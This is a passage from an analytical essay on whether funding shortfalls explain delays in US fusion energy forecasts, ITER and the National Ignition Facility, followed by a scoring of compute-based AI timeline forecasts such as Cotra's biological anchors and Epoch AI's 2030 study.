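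The first row is more surprising because the government paid slightly more than Logic II required in 1978 and 1979, and the two sums are almost equal over the first three years. Defenders often say that funding never reached even Logic II, the cheapest path with a date, as Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues (1990) did in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy*. The gap opened afterward. In 1978 dollars, the budget stayed at roughly $300 million a year until 1984, while Logic II called for it to climb past $400 million. The budget then fell to $173 million in 1990 and $99 million in 1998. The MIT group that dated the cuts to the end of the 1970s and Paz-Soldan, who dated the collapse to the late 1980s, were describing two stages of this decline.

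Others held money back before Congress did. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the fusion office had received 7% less than it asked for in 1977 and 28% less in 1978. Yet Rowberg's table shows Congress appropriating more than the administration requested in both years. Both accounts can be true if other officials cut the fusion office's requests before Congress saw them. The fusion office told GAO that it had followed Logic III until recently and would now miss its milestones.

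#### A date in law, without the money

In September 1980, Congress tried to restore the schedule by passing the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act*, which set national goals of an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The date for the plant was about the same as in ERDA's plan, but the milestone was easier because the plant no longer had to be economically competitive.

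The Act includes a finding that a lack of funds, "rather than technical barriers", was limiting progress. But the department that would have spent the money had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

The lawmakers also found that a faster program would need 25% more funding in each of 1982 and 1983, and double the current level within seven years, before counting inflation. But they authorized no specific amounts, leaving those to later annual bills. The budget rose by 16% in 1982 and 2% in 1983. By 1987, seven years after the Act, it had fallen by about a third in real terms instead of doubling.

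Stephen Dean writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that nobody implemented the Act's provisions. He was well placed to know, but he is not a neutral source. He chaired the 1976 planning group, helped write the Baldwin plan in 1990 and later ran Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion.

#### New dates in 1990, and none after 1996

In 1990, fusion planners proposed new dates for a demonstration plant. Baldwin and colleagues, a group of laboratory and industry leaders, proposed about 2020 if the yearly budget rose to about $600 million by the middle of the decade. A government advisory committee under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended 2025. According to Dean, the committee assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, and that the US would build a new tokamak to study burning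 plasmas. The government did not build the tokamak, and the 1996 budget was $244 million.

These are conditional forecasts like those of 1976, with a later date. The official American date for a demonstration plant moved from 1998 in Logic III to the committee's 2025. It slipped 27 years in 14, or about 1.9 years per year. At each stage the planners could correctly say that the government had not funded the program needed to meet the previous date.

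The 1996 figure resulted from a cut of about a third in a single year. (Rowberg writes 40%, but the amounts in his table give 34%.) Congress told the department to concentrate on the underlying science. Fusion Energy Base's *Recalling a prediction of the 1996 US fusion restructuring plan* recounts that this ended what officials had called a "goal-oriented, fusion development program". American government forecasts stopped receding for a while because the restructured program set no target date for a demonstration plant.

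### Was fusion a number of dollars away?

The MIT researchers who answered questions on Slashdot preferred to say that fusion was about $80 billion away rather than a number of years away. One advantage of this kind of claim is that people can test it even if funding comes slowly. If money is what separates researchers from a plant, each dollar usefully spent should reduce the remaining cost by about a dollar.

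Baldwin and colleagues give most of the figures for such a test, in 1990 dollars. They report ERDA's 1976 estimate that an American demonstration plant would cost $36 billion in total. The government had already spent $3 billion, so $33 billion remained. By 1990 it had spent another $8 billion, which should have left $25 billion. Baldwin and colleagues estimated the remaining cost at $18 billion.

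Measured from 1976, fusion came closer faster than the spending alone would explain. Part of the reason is that other countries were now expected to share the cost. Baldwin and colleagues expected the US to contribute $1.6 billion toward ITER, which they estimated would cost $4.9 billion to build. They also planned a narrower program. The lower US cost therefore doesn't mean that $15 billion worth of the work was done.

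The starting point matters a great deal here. In 1979 a House committee asked the Department of Energy what a plant in 2000 would cost, and Rowberg records the answer as $11.9 billion from 1981 onward, in 1981 dollars. That is about $17 billion in 1990 dollars. Repeating the test from there gives the opposite result:

| Starting estimate | Still needed at the start | Spent by 1990 | Should remain in 1990 | Estimate made in 1990 |
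|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $33 billion | $8 billion | $25 billion | $18 billion |
| 1979 | $17 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |

From 1976, each dollar spent seems to have reduced the remaining cost by nearly two dollars. From 1979, the government spent about $5 billion, but the remaining cost did not fall, even with foreign partners.

The two starting estimates may not cover the same work, and the 1979 one came while Congress was considering whether to speed up the program, when a low figure would have been welcome. But if the estimated remaining cost could fall by half in three years, while the government spent only a couple of billion dollars, the estimates are too imprecise to measure how far away fusion is by the money left to spend. The MIT group's $80 billion doesn't resolve this, because it covers worldwide spending and isn't comparable with either American figure.

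### The milestone that had its money

The dates for a demonstration plant are untestable because the government did not fund any of the programs that led to one. However, GAO lists testable dates that officials estimated in 1976 for an earlier milestone, "scientific feasibility". The department defined this as getting more energy out of the fusion reactions than it took to create the conditions for them, which means a gain above 1, slightly more than scientific breakeven. The estimated date was 1981 under every budget from Logic II up.

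Appropriations matched Logic II through 1980. The fusion office also protected this part of the work when money ran short, making its largest cuts in long-range engineering and putting its resources into theory and physics. The funding condition was therefore roughly met for this one forecast, so anyone can score it.

The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), at Princeton, was to be the first large American device to burn deuterium and tritium. The 1976 plan scheduled it to start operating in mid-1981. By 1979 officials expected it to start in March 1982 and blamed limited funding for the delay. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982.

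TFTR's delay of about eighteen months was respectable for a machine of its size. The result took far longer, as Princeton did not begin experiments with a full mixture of deuterium and tritium until December 1993. In 1994 TFTR produced a record 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of about 0.3. Congress had it shut down in 1997, and it never reached breakeven.

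Lack of money may explain some of the delay, but it explains TFTR's low energy gain less well. ERDA planned about 20 megawatts of heating beams for the machine, and the record run used about twice that. Even with that heating and the right fuel, the run produced less than a third of the energy needed for breakeven.

Forecasts based on measurements were also too high. Baldwin and colleagues reported in 1990 that TFTR had reached an "equivalent" gain of about 0.5. They had used a run with deuterium alone to calculate what the machine would have done with tritium. When Princeton later used tritium, the best gain was a little over half the calculated figure.

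The same plan reports that gain had improved by a factor of more than 10,000 since 1976. According to Rowberg, the best gain with deuterium and tritium by 2000 was about 0.6. Missing by a factor of two to four after an improvement that large is not bad for a physics forecast, but it is bad for a forecast of dates, which Congress had asked for.

#### What the auditors found in 1979

GAO had noticed the pattern before TFTR was finished. Officials told Congress in 1970 that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they said the program was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. In 1975 they still expected this, but by 1979 the expected date was the mid-1980s. If we take 1978 and 1985 as the midpoints of those ranges, the date slipped seven years in the six years after 1973, a drift of about 1.2. For laser fusion, the expected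 date slipped from 1978 to between 1984 and 1988 in four years, a drift of about 2.

These dates receded while appropriations for magnetic fusion grew more than fivefold in real terms between 1973 and 1979. The 1980 date had also been conditional. Officials offered it "assuming adequate funding", in Rowberg's words, and Congress responded by raising the budget above the request. This is perhaps the best evidence in the American record against the view that fusion dates slipped only for lack of money. The condition was vague, so a determined defender of that view can still say the funding was inadequate, though it was far more than the program had ever had.

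GAO concluded that past predictions of breakeven had been overly optimistic, and that it was too early to assume anyone had identified all the problems. It asked the Secretary of Energy to describe fusion in budget requests as a long-term option with unknown potential. About a year later, Congress passed the Act, which found that progress was limited by funding.

Not every outside expert thought the program was too slow. GAO describes two reviews from June 1978. A group set up by the Department of Energy thought it too risky to concentrate on one leading design and leave the engineering problems for later. Another, set up by the White House science office, criticized both the magnetic and the laser programs for trying to "move ahead too rapidly" without properly assessing the results they had. GAO itself thought the program had the balance about right by 1979, but the 1978 reviewers had seen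 problems beyond the budget.

### The "fusion never" chart

Most people who know the 1976 plan know it from a chart of yearly fusion spending. Several rising curves show budgets that would lead to a reactor by different dates, and a low line shows a budget that would never lead to one. A black line for actual spending is below all of these for most of its length. Dean published a simpler version in 2004 that compared Logic III with actual budgets and with the increases that later panels had proposed. The fuller chart spread after the MIT group included it in its 2012 answers, with the amounts in 2012 dollars.

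The chart adds a record of actual later spending to the plan, and that record is accurate enough. It also adds a certainty that the plan lacked. ERDA had written that a practical system "might never be built" at the pace of Logic I, but retellings changed this to "never". An article quoted in Slashdot's *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?* even attributes the phrase "Fusion Never" to the 1976 study.

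The chart also omits the effect of results. It gives one date for each budget, but results could move the Logic III plant from 1995 to 2005, and poor results would leave it with no date. The forecast of scientific feasibility in 1981 is missing too, although it is the one whose condition came close to being met. Because money is the only variable shown, readers naturally conclude that nothing else affected the dates.

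The blog post *What's the deal with fusion power?* (2016) concludes that the planners' "prediction was correct", because they foresaw no reactor at low funding, funding was even lower, and no reactor came. This is true of the lowest line on the chart. The other lines assumed higher funding that never came, so the missing reactor neither confirms nor refutes them.

The budget record shows only that it is unfair to count 1990, 1998 or 2005 as broken promises, because each date depended on funding that the government did not provide. We can't tell from the record whether the program would have met those dates with the funding. The closest test is the scientific milestone, which the program missed despite having the money. That miss should lower a reader's confidence in the later dates, which depended on harder steps, though it is unclear by how much.

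The chart's black line also shows only American spending. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the US accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in years of work. If that share had held until 1998, the world would have spent about three times the American $4.5 billion, or $13.6 billion in 1978 dollars, which is not far short of Logic III's planned $15.5 billion. The true figure may be higher, since by 2000 the European and Japanese programs were considerably larger than the American one.

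This calculation is crude, because a year of work did not cost the same everywhere and the money was split among several programs. The US, Europe and Japan each built a large tokamak of the same generation in the 1980s, whereas under Logic III the US would have moved on to a test reactor and then an experimental power reactor. A single program with the same money might have got further. But the worldwide shortfall in fusion funding was probably much smaller than the chart suggests, and no country had a demonstration plant in 1998.

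## ITER and the National Ignition Facility, which were funded and still ran late

The American program of 1976 never got its money, so we can't tell from its history what the money would have achieved. Two later projects got all or most of their funding. ITER's members have kept paying for their tokamak in southern France although its estimated cost has more than tripled. In California, the US government paid about twice the planned price for the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Both projects still ran many years late, which is hard to explain if fusion lacked only money.

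### ITER's official dates

In the mid-1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up the idea of a joint fusion machine, which became ITER, as a way to ease the Cold War. By 1997 the partners had a complete design. According to the Institute for Progress, the machine was to produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power, reach ignition, cost $10 billion and be ready in 2008. Japan then asked for a three-year delay, and the US left in 1998. The remaining partners cut the power to 500 megawatts and gave up on ignition, which halved the estimated cost. The US rejoined in 2003, and in 2006 the members agreed to build the smaller machine and start it in 2016.

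*Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) puts ITER's original cost at €5.9 billion and the estimate ten years later at about €20 billion. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reports an increase of more than €5 billion, or 82%, over the 2010 estimates. This implies a 2010 figure a little above €6 billion, presumably for Europe's share alone, since the auditors who calculated the increase were reviewing Europe's contribution. ITER Organization's *Press conference* puts the additional cost of the latest plan at €5 billion, which the members were still reviewing.

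| Official plan | First operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 design | 2008 | $10 billion |
| 2006 agreement, smaller machine | 2016 | €5.9 billion |
| 2010 baseline | 2019 | A little over €6 billion, probably for Europe's share |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | €5 billion more |

(A baseline is a project's official statement of its scope, schedule and cost.)

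Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's planned date for first operation moved from 2016 to 2034. It slipped 18 years in 18 years, a drift of one year per year, so by this measure ITER fits the old joke that fusion is always the same number of years away.

The scientific milestones that follow first operation moved much less. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi compared the 2016 and 2024 plans in ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). The table also includes the project's end date, which the European Court of Auditors reported.

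| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 1.1 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | About 0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 0.4 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 0.5 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 | 2.1 |

A journalist could therefore report a delay of zero, three, four, nine or seventeen years. The four-year figure seems the fairest, because it measures the delay to experiments with deuterium and tritium plasmas, which ITER exists to study. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 was to be a brief hydrogen test at 1/150 of full current, without several important parts, including the divertor, which absorbs the plasma's exhaust heat. ITER Organization now concedes that the planned test had "relatively minimal scientific value". If the managers had held it on time, they could have announced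 that they met the date despite achieving very little.

ITER seems to have no agreed total cost. The auditors report that the estimate for Europe's part rose from €21.2 billion at the end of 2023 to €25.8 billion a year later, mainly because of the new plan. In November 2026, a trade publication put the cost of the entire project at €22 billion. That is less than the later estimate for Europe's part alone, although Europe pays a little under half of the construction costs. Members mostly contribute finished components instead of cash, and each pays its own manufacturers, so no single budget records the total cost.

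The ITER Council, which represents the members' governments, let the staff follow the 2024 plan but had still not formally approved it when the auditors reported in September 2025. The agreement that set up ITER expires in 2042. The Council can extend it to 2052, but the plan runs until 2059. A French decree also requires the machine to be in operation before April 2037.

ITER's construction has gone well since 2024. On November 25 and 26, 2026, a crew lowered the seventh of the reactor vessel's nine sections into place, with less than five centimetres to spare on either side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the project about six months ahead of the 2024 plan, with the last two sections due by spring or early summer 2027. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gave the final section's installation as about a year away,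 so the date has moved slightly earlier. The crew must then align the sections and weld them into one sealed chamber.

### What made ITER late

Plasma physics has hardly delayed ITER, because ITER has not yet held any plasma. The nearest thing to a physics delay is the change of inner wall material from beryllium to tungsten, which a power plant is more likely to use. Tungsten requires much more heating power, including 48 additional microwave sources. Any surprises from the plasma will come after 2034, so the date for deuterium and tritium operation still depends on the plasma behaving as expected, which nobody has tested at this scale.

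Engineering faults delayed ITER. It is nearly ten times as large and heavy as the biggest existing tokamaks, and its manufacturers were making many of the parts for the first time. The ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* mentions defects in sections of the vacuum vessel and in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. Workers had to repair the sections and replace corroded pipes. These repairs held up other work until September 2024, according to NEI Magazine.

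Other causes were organisational. Barabaschi admitted that some of the planning for manufacturing and assembly was too optimistic, and that the project's culture had contributed to poor quality. Becoulet, presenting the new plan, more bluntly cited "unrealistic plans" and also listed problems with the regulator. Dividing the manufacturing among seven members made these problems worse, since a late or faulty section from one member can hold up everyone else's. The pandemic, over which managers had little control, also closed factories and made inspections difficult.

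None of these lists includes late payments. ITER's managers depend on the members for their budget and have a reason not to blame them in public, so the omission is only weak evidence that the payments were adequate. But the managers had no obvious reason to make up the problem of corroded pipes.

### The laser that would not ignite

NIF is a simpler test of whether a lack of money explains fusion's delays, because one government paid and one laboratory was in charge. After the US stopped testing nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, weapons designers needed another way to check their computer models, and Livermore proposed a laser that would ignite tiny capsules of fusion fuel. The US budget for laser fusion nearly tripled, from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999. The laboratory planned to finish NIF in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but finished it in 2009 for about $4 billion.

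NIF's 192 laser beams heat the inner walls of a small metal can rather than striking the fuel directly. The hot walls fill the can with X-rays, which blast away the outer surface of a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule inside, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. If this squeezes the fuel hard and evenly enough, its center begins to fuse, and the heat from that fusion spreads the burn outward.

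Livermore ran its first ignition campaign until the deadline for ignition at the end of September 2012. The best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy, but ignition required more than a million. The designers had based their models partly on experiments with smaller lasers. One of these, Livermore's Nova, delivered only a few percent of NIF's energy and had also failed to reach ignition.

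The models were wrong about several things. Plasma inside the can reflected some of the laser light back out, and crossing beams exchanged energy, so the X-rays were weaker and less even than the designers had calculated. The capsule then collapsed into a lopsided shape. Tiny bumps on its surface, and the thin plastic film that held it in place, caused ripples that grew during the collapse and pushed shell material into the hot fuel, where it radiated heat away. The designers knew about most of these effects, but computers of the time could not simulate all of them in three dimensions, so they used simplifications that had worked in smaller experiments.

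These errors reduced the energy output so much because ignition is a threshold. Fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel fuses faster, so the energy released climbs steeply once the process starts. NIF reached between a third and a half of the pressure it needed, but released less than a hundredth of the energy. This makes it hard to predict when ignition will happen, because researchers can be within a factor of three of the required conditions and still get very little energy out.

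#### The 2022 shot and later ones

Over the next ten years the researchers switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones, made the capsules smoother, changed the timing of the laser pulse and raised its energy slightly. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. The laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion produced.

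Even here the date depends on the milestone. A shot in August 2021 released about 1.3 megajoules, less than the laser put in, but some of the scientists argued that it met the physical definition of ignition because fusion heated the fuel faster than the fuel lost energy. Most people count the 2022 shot, because it was the first to release more energy than the laser delivered.

NIF's best result up to early 2026 came in April 2025, when about 2.1 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of just over 4. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion institute, told Gizmodo that NIF had achieved ignition ten times.

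John Holdren, who wrote the Belfer Center's critique of fusion publicity, is much less impressed. He calculates that the fusion energy from the April 2025 shot, if converted to electricity, would have replaced about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used. NIF fires about two shots a day, while a laser power plant would need about ten per second. Its fuel capsules cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and a plant could afford only a few cents for each. Ma herself points out that NIF wasn't designed to be an efficient source of energy, so its distance from a power plant is not a failure of the project. But this also means that ignition, even on time, would not have brought a laser power plant very close.

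### The delay as a ratio

Delays are easier to compare as multiples of the planned time:

delay ratio = (actual date − start) / (planned date − start)

Livermore began building NIF in 1997 and planned to finish in five years, but took twelve, 2.4 times as long as planned. (Counting from 1995, when the project existed mainly on paper, the ratio is 2.0.) ITER's members planned ten years from the 2006 agreement, and the current plan implies 28, so the ratio is at least 2.8 and will rise if the date slips again. The ratio for ignition was higher still, at about 3.9. Researchers had three and a half years from the laser's completion in March 2009 to meet the deadline, and they needed almost fourteen.

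For a project that finishes, the average date drift between the first forecast and the actual event is 1 − 1/ratio. The average drift was 0.58 for NIF's construction and 0.74 for the wait for ignition after the laser was ready. This average is below 1 for any project that finishes, however late.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Congress had paid for the aggressive budget of 1976, Logic III. ERDA's planners gave themselves twenty years, from 1978 to 1998. Stretching those years by the ratios of actual fusion projects gives these dates:

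| Ratio borrowed from | Ratio | Logic III plant |
|---|---|---|
| Building TFTR, 1976 to 1982 | 1.3 | 2004 |
| Building NIF | 2.4 | 2026 |
| ITER's first operation, if it starts in 2034 | 2.8 | 2034 |
| Ignition at NIF after the laser was ready | 3.9 | 2056 |

None of these is an estimate of what would have happened. ITER and NIF were chosen because they are famous for being late, which biases the ratios upward. On the other hand, Logic III required several new machines in a row, and a demonstration plant would have been harder to build than TFTR. The table mainly shows that full funding would not have guaranteed a plant in 1998. Delays like those in real fusion projects could have pushed a fully funded plant back by six to nearly sixty years.

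A delay also raises the amount that counts as full funding. Logic III was to cost $15.5 billion over twenty years, in 1978 dollars. If it had taken 2.4 times as long at the same average yearly budget, it would have cost about $37 billion. In 1998, Congress would have paid the full planned amount without getting a plant, and the researchers would have been asking for another $22 billion.

### Whether ITER's money came on time

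Defenders of fusion can reply, with good reason, that ITER never had the funding it needed, because its money came late and through many governments. The US withdrew for five years, and after it rejoined, Congress refused nearly all of the contribution requested for 2008. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) records a cut of €1,052 million, or 18.9%, to Europe's 2021–2027 budget for ITER, spread over 2023 to 2025. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion startup, says of government funding generally that "it was never enough". He adds that many researchers who left the field in the lean years did not return, a loss that later funding doesn't repair.

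ITER faced a new funding shortfall in 2026. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from a union of EU staff, says that in June the Council told managers to plan for about €170 million a year less, roughly a fifth of ITER's income. The managers proposed cutting 6–8% of posts and postponing work on about twenty systems. The union was protesting the dismissals, so its letter is not neutral, but it quotes specific messages to staff.

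The timing of the cuts is awkward for the defenders. ITER's managers had publicly acknowledged by October 2020 that they would miss the 2025 date, and the European cuts came only in 2023. That year the European agency committed just 70% of its available operational money, according to the European Court of Auditors, so a lack of money was not obviously holding it back. The accounts give no reason for the cuts, but governments may well have reduced the budget because the project was late. The 2026 shortfall cannot explain any delay before then. It could affect the 2034 date, although managers say they have mostly postponed work that does not determine when ITER starts. If that date slips too, defenders will this time be able to cite a shortfall documented eight years in advance.

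The reply also depends on what the condition was. If it was "funds as planned", ITER met it, since its members' funding has far exceeded the €5.9 billion in the original plan. If it was "funds as needed", it has the same weakness as Paz-Soldan's "sub-critical" funding, because people learn how much money a machine needs by building it, and every fault raises the cost.

A better version of the defence is about organisation instead of money. Logic III would have been a single national program, which might have avoided ITER's disputes among members and divided manufacturing. This is a fair reason not to apply ITER's ratio to it. But NIF had one government, one laboratory and a rapidly growing budget, and it still took 2.4 times as long as planned to build. The physics then took ten years longer than expected, and extra construction money could not have prevented that delay.

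Some earlier machines never got those extra years. In the 1980s Livermore completed a large magnetic mirror experiment, and the government mothballed it the next day and later cancelled it without ever running it. NIF got more time, partly because weapons designers wanted it whether or not it met its deadline. In 2011 Steven Koonin, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, warned that ignition might require "some science discovery". NIF missed its deadline the following year and achieved ignition ten years and two months after that deadline, so the failure in 2012 was not proof that the laser could never ignite its fuel.

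## AI forecasts that depend on computing power and spending

A few AI forecasters have derived dates from the resources that researchers would have, as ERDA's planners did in 1976. The best-known example is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Unlike fusion researchers, AI researchers got the money, in some cases faster than the forecasters assumed, so parts of these forecasts can be scored.

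The main resource is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That may not be the year when such a model first exists. She needed to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and when that much compute would become affordable.

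Nobody knew how much compute general intelligence requires, so Cotra turned to the human brain and estimated how much calculation went into producing it. The answer depends on what one counts. She used six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, summarized in a 2022 guide to her report:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
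|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much calculation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that needs seconds or minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Medium horizon | The same, with minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Long horizon | The same, with weeks to decades per lesson | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
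| Evolution | As much calculation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change has made it better. It might be very short for writing a sentence and very long for running a company. The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a tiny worm. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

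For the second estimate she projected three trends, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) also sets out. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that figure to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

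A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these numbers give a date. By 2025 a dollar buys four times as much computation as in 2020, so a $1 billion training run uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms are also four times as efficient, which makes the run equivalent to one of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020. After 2025 the three trends multiply that figure by about 2.5 each year. It must grow by a factor of nearly 19 million to reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which takes about 19 years, so somebody can afford to train the model in about 2044.

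Cotra did this for the whole range of anchors and got a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050. Epoch AI points out that the model excludes outside events that could hamper AI development, so these are conditional forecasts. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the report, that the estimates were "very much in flux".

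In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, a drift of −5 years per year. Her main reason was that she had adopted an easier milestone. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to the rest. Part of the ten-year shift therefore came from the change of milestone and is not evidence of faster progress.

Cotra also wrote the predictions for 2026 that turned out too cautious about software tasks. In that set, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would become almost fully automated that year. In 2020, she had given a 10% chance that transformative AI would be developed by 2031.

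### Epoch's study of the limits to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined the narrower question of whether developers could keep increasing training compute fourfold every year until 2030. That growth would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times as large as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run possible under each of several limits.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
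|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words or images) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because many training steps must wait for earlier ones to finish. A run of a few months can therefore fit only a limited number of steps, however many chips a developer buys.

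Epoch expected developers to reach the limit on power first. Meta's Llama 3.1 had used 27 megawatts for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run projected for 2030 was 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts, at a time when all US data centers together were using about 20 gigawatts.

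Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be possible. It did not study whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Like the forecast ERDA gave Congress, Epoch's forecast was about what engineers could build if somebody paid for it.

Owen (2025) came to the same view a year later in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a study that Epoch AI says Google DeepMind commissioned. Owen also predicted that by 2030 the larger models would write scientific software from plain descriptions, help mathematicians turn proofs into a form that computers can check, and answer hard questions about biology protocols. The full report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, predicted less progress in physical research than in digital research. Any drug approved by 2030, for instance, would already have been in development in 2025.

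### Did the money come?

For the fusion plan, this check meant comparing ERDA's yearly budgets with what Congress paid. For AI forecasts, it means comparing the assumed trends with figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) and its list of the largest known training runs.

| Quantity | Assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (implied by Cotra's trends) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (xAI's Grok 4) |
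| Growth in the cost of training | 1.4 times a year after 2025 (Cotra) | 3.5 times a year |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.3 times a year (Cotra) | 1.5 times a year since 2023 |
| Growth in training compute | 4 times a year (Epoch, 2024) | 5 times a year since 2020 |

The remarkable accuracy of the forecast in the first row may be partly luck. In 2022 Cotra concluded that a dollar in 2020 had bought almost ten times as much compute as she had assumed. If so, her $1 billion would have paid for a training run several times larger than Grok 4's, and two of her errors roughly cancelled out.

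The last row mostly covers years before Epoch's study, so it is a weak test. Comparing GPT-4, released in March 2023, with Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a better one. Training compute grew 25-fold in those 28 months, or almost exactly fourfold a year. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, it must grow another 400-fold, which means tripling every year to get there by the end of 2030, or nearly quadrupling to get there by the start. Developers publish little about their newest models, so one of them may already have used more compute than Grok 4.

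Companies' total spending supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. These totals include experiments and running finished models for customers, so they aren't directly comparable with Cotra's figure for one run. But under her assumptions, the largest run of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion, less than 3% of the spending OpenAI expected that year.

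The US government spent a total of $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars on magnetic fusion from 1978 to 1998, or very roughly $20 billion today. Anthropic now spends that much on computing in about six months.

### Scoring the forecasts

Since the funding arrived, forecasters who were wrong can't attribute their errors to a lack of money. They may have misjudged how much compute there would be or what it would achieve.

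Cotra's larger error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of her assumed trends with Epoch's data. She expected effective compute, which is compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. (The 2.5 in the calculation above is the slower growth she expected after 2025.) Algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times she had assumed. Dividing out these gains shows that compute itself grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, against the 2.8 she expected. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the error therefore came from algorithms and a quarter from compute.

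Over five years, the gap between growth of 3.6 and 10.7 times a year compounds to a factor of about 230. Putting the faster algorithmic progress into the medium-horizon calculation, and changing nothing else, moves the date from about 2044 to 2032. This somewhat overstates the change because it ignores Cotra's ceiling on total gains from algorithms. Crox got a similar result with Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, where Epoch's numbers moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

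Cotra based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate because she expected progress on a broader task to be harder. She acknowledged spending less time on this trend than on any other. Even the study's own rate was an efficiency gain of only 1.7 times a year, so using it unchanged would have removed less than half of the error.

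The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and picked out the algorithm estimate as a weak one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had used single values for trends she should have treated as uncertain. Readers who changed her numbers could easily miss the problem. When Astral Codex Ten altered several of them at once in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, because some changes brought the date closer and others pushed it back.

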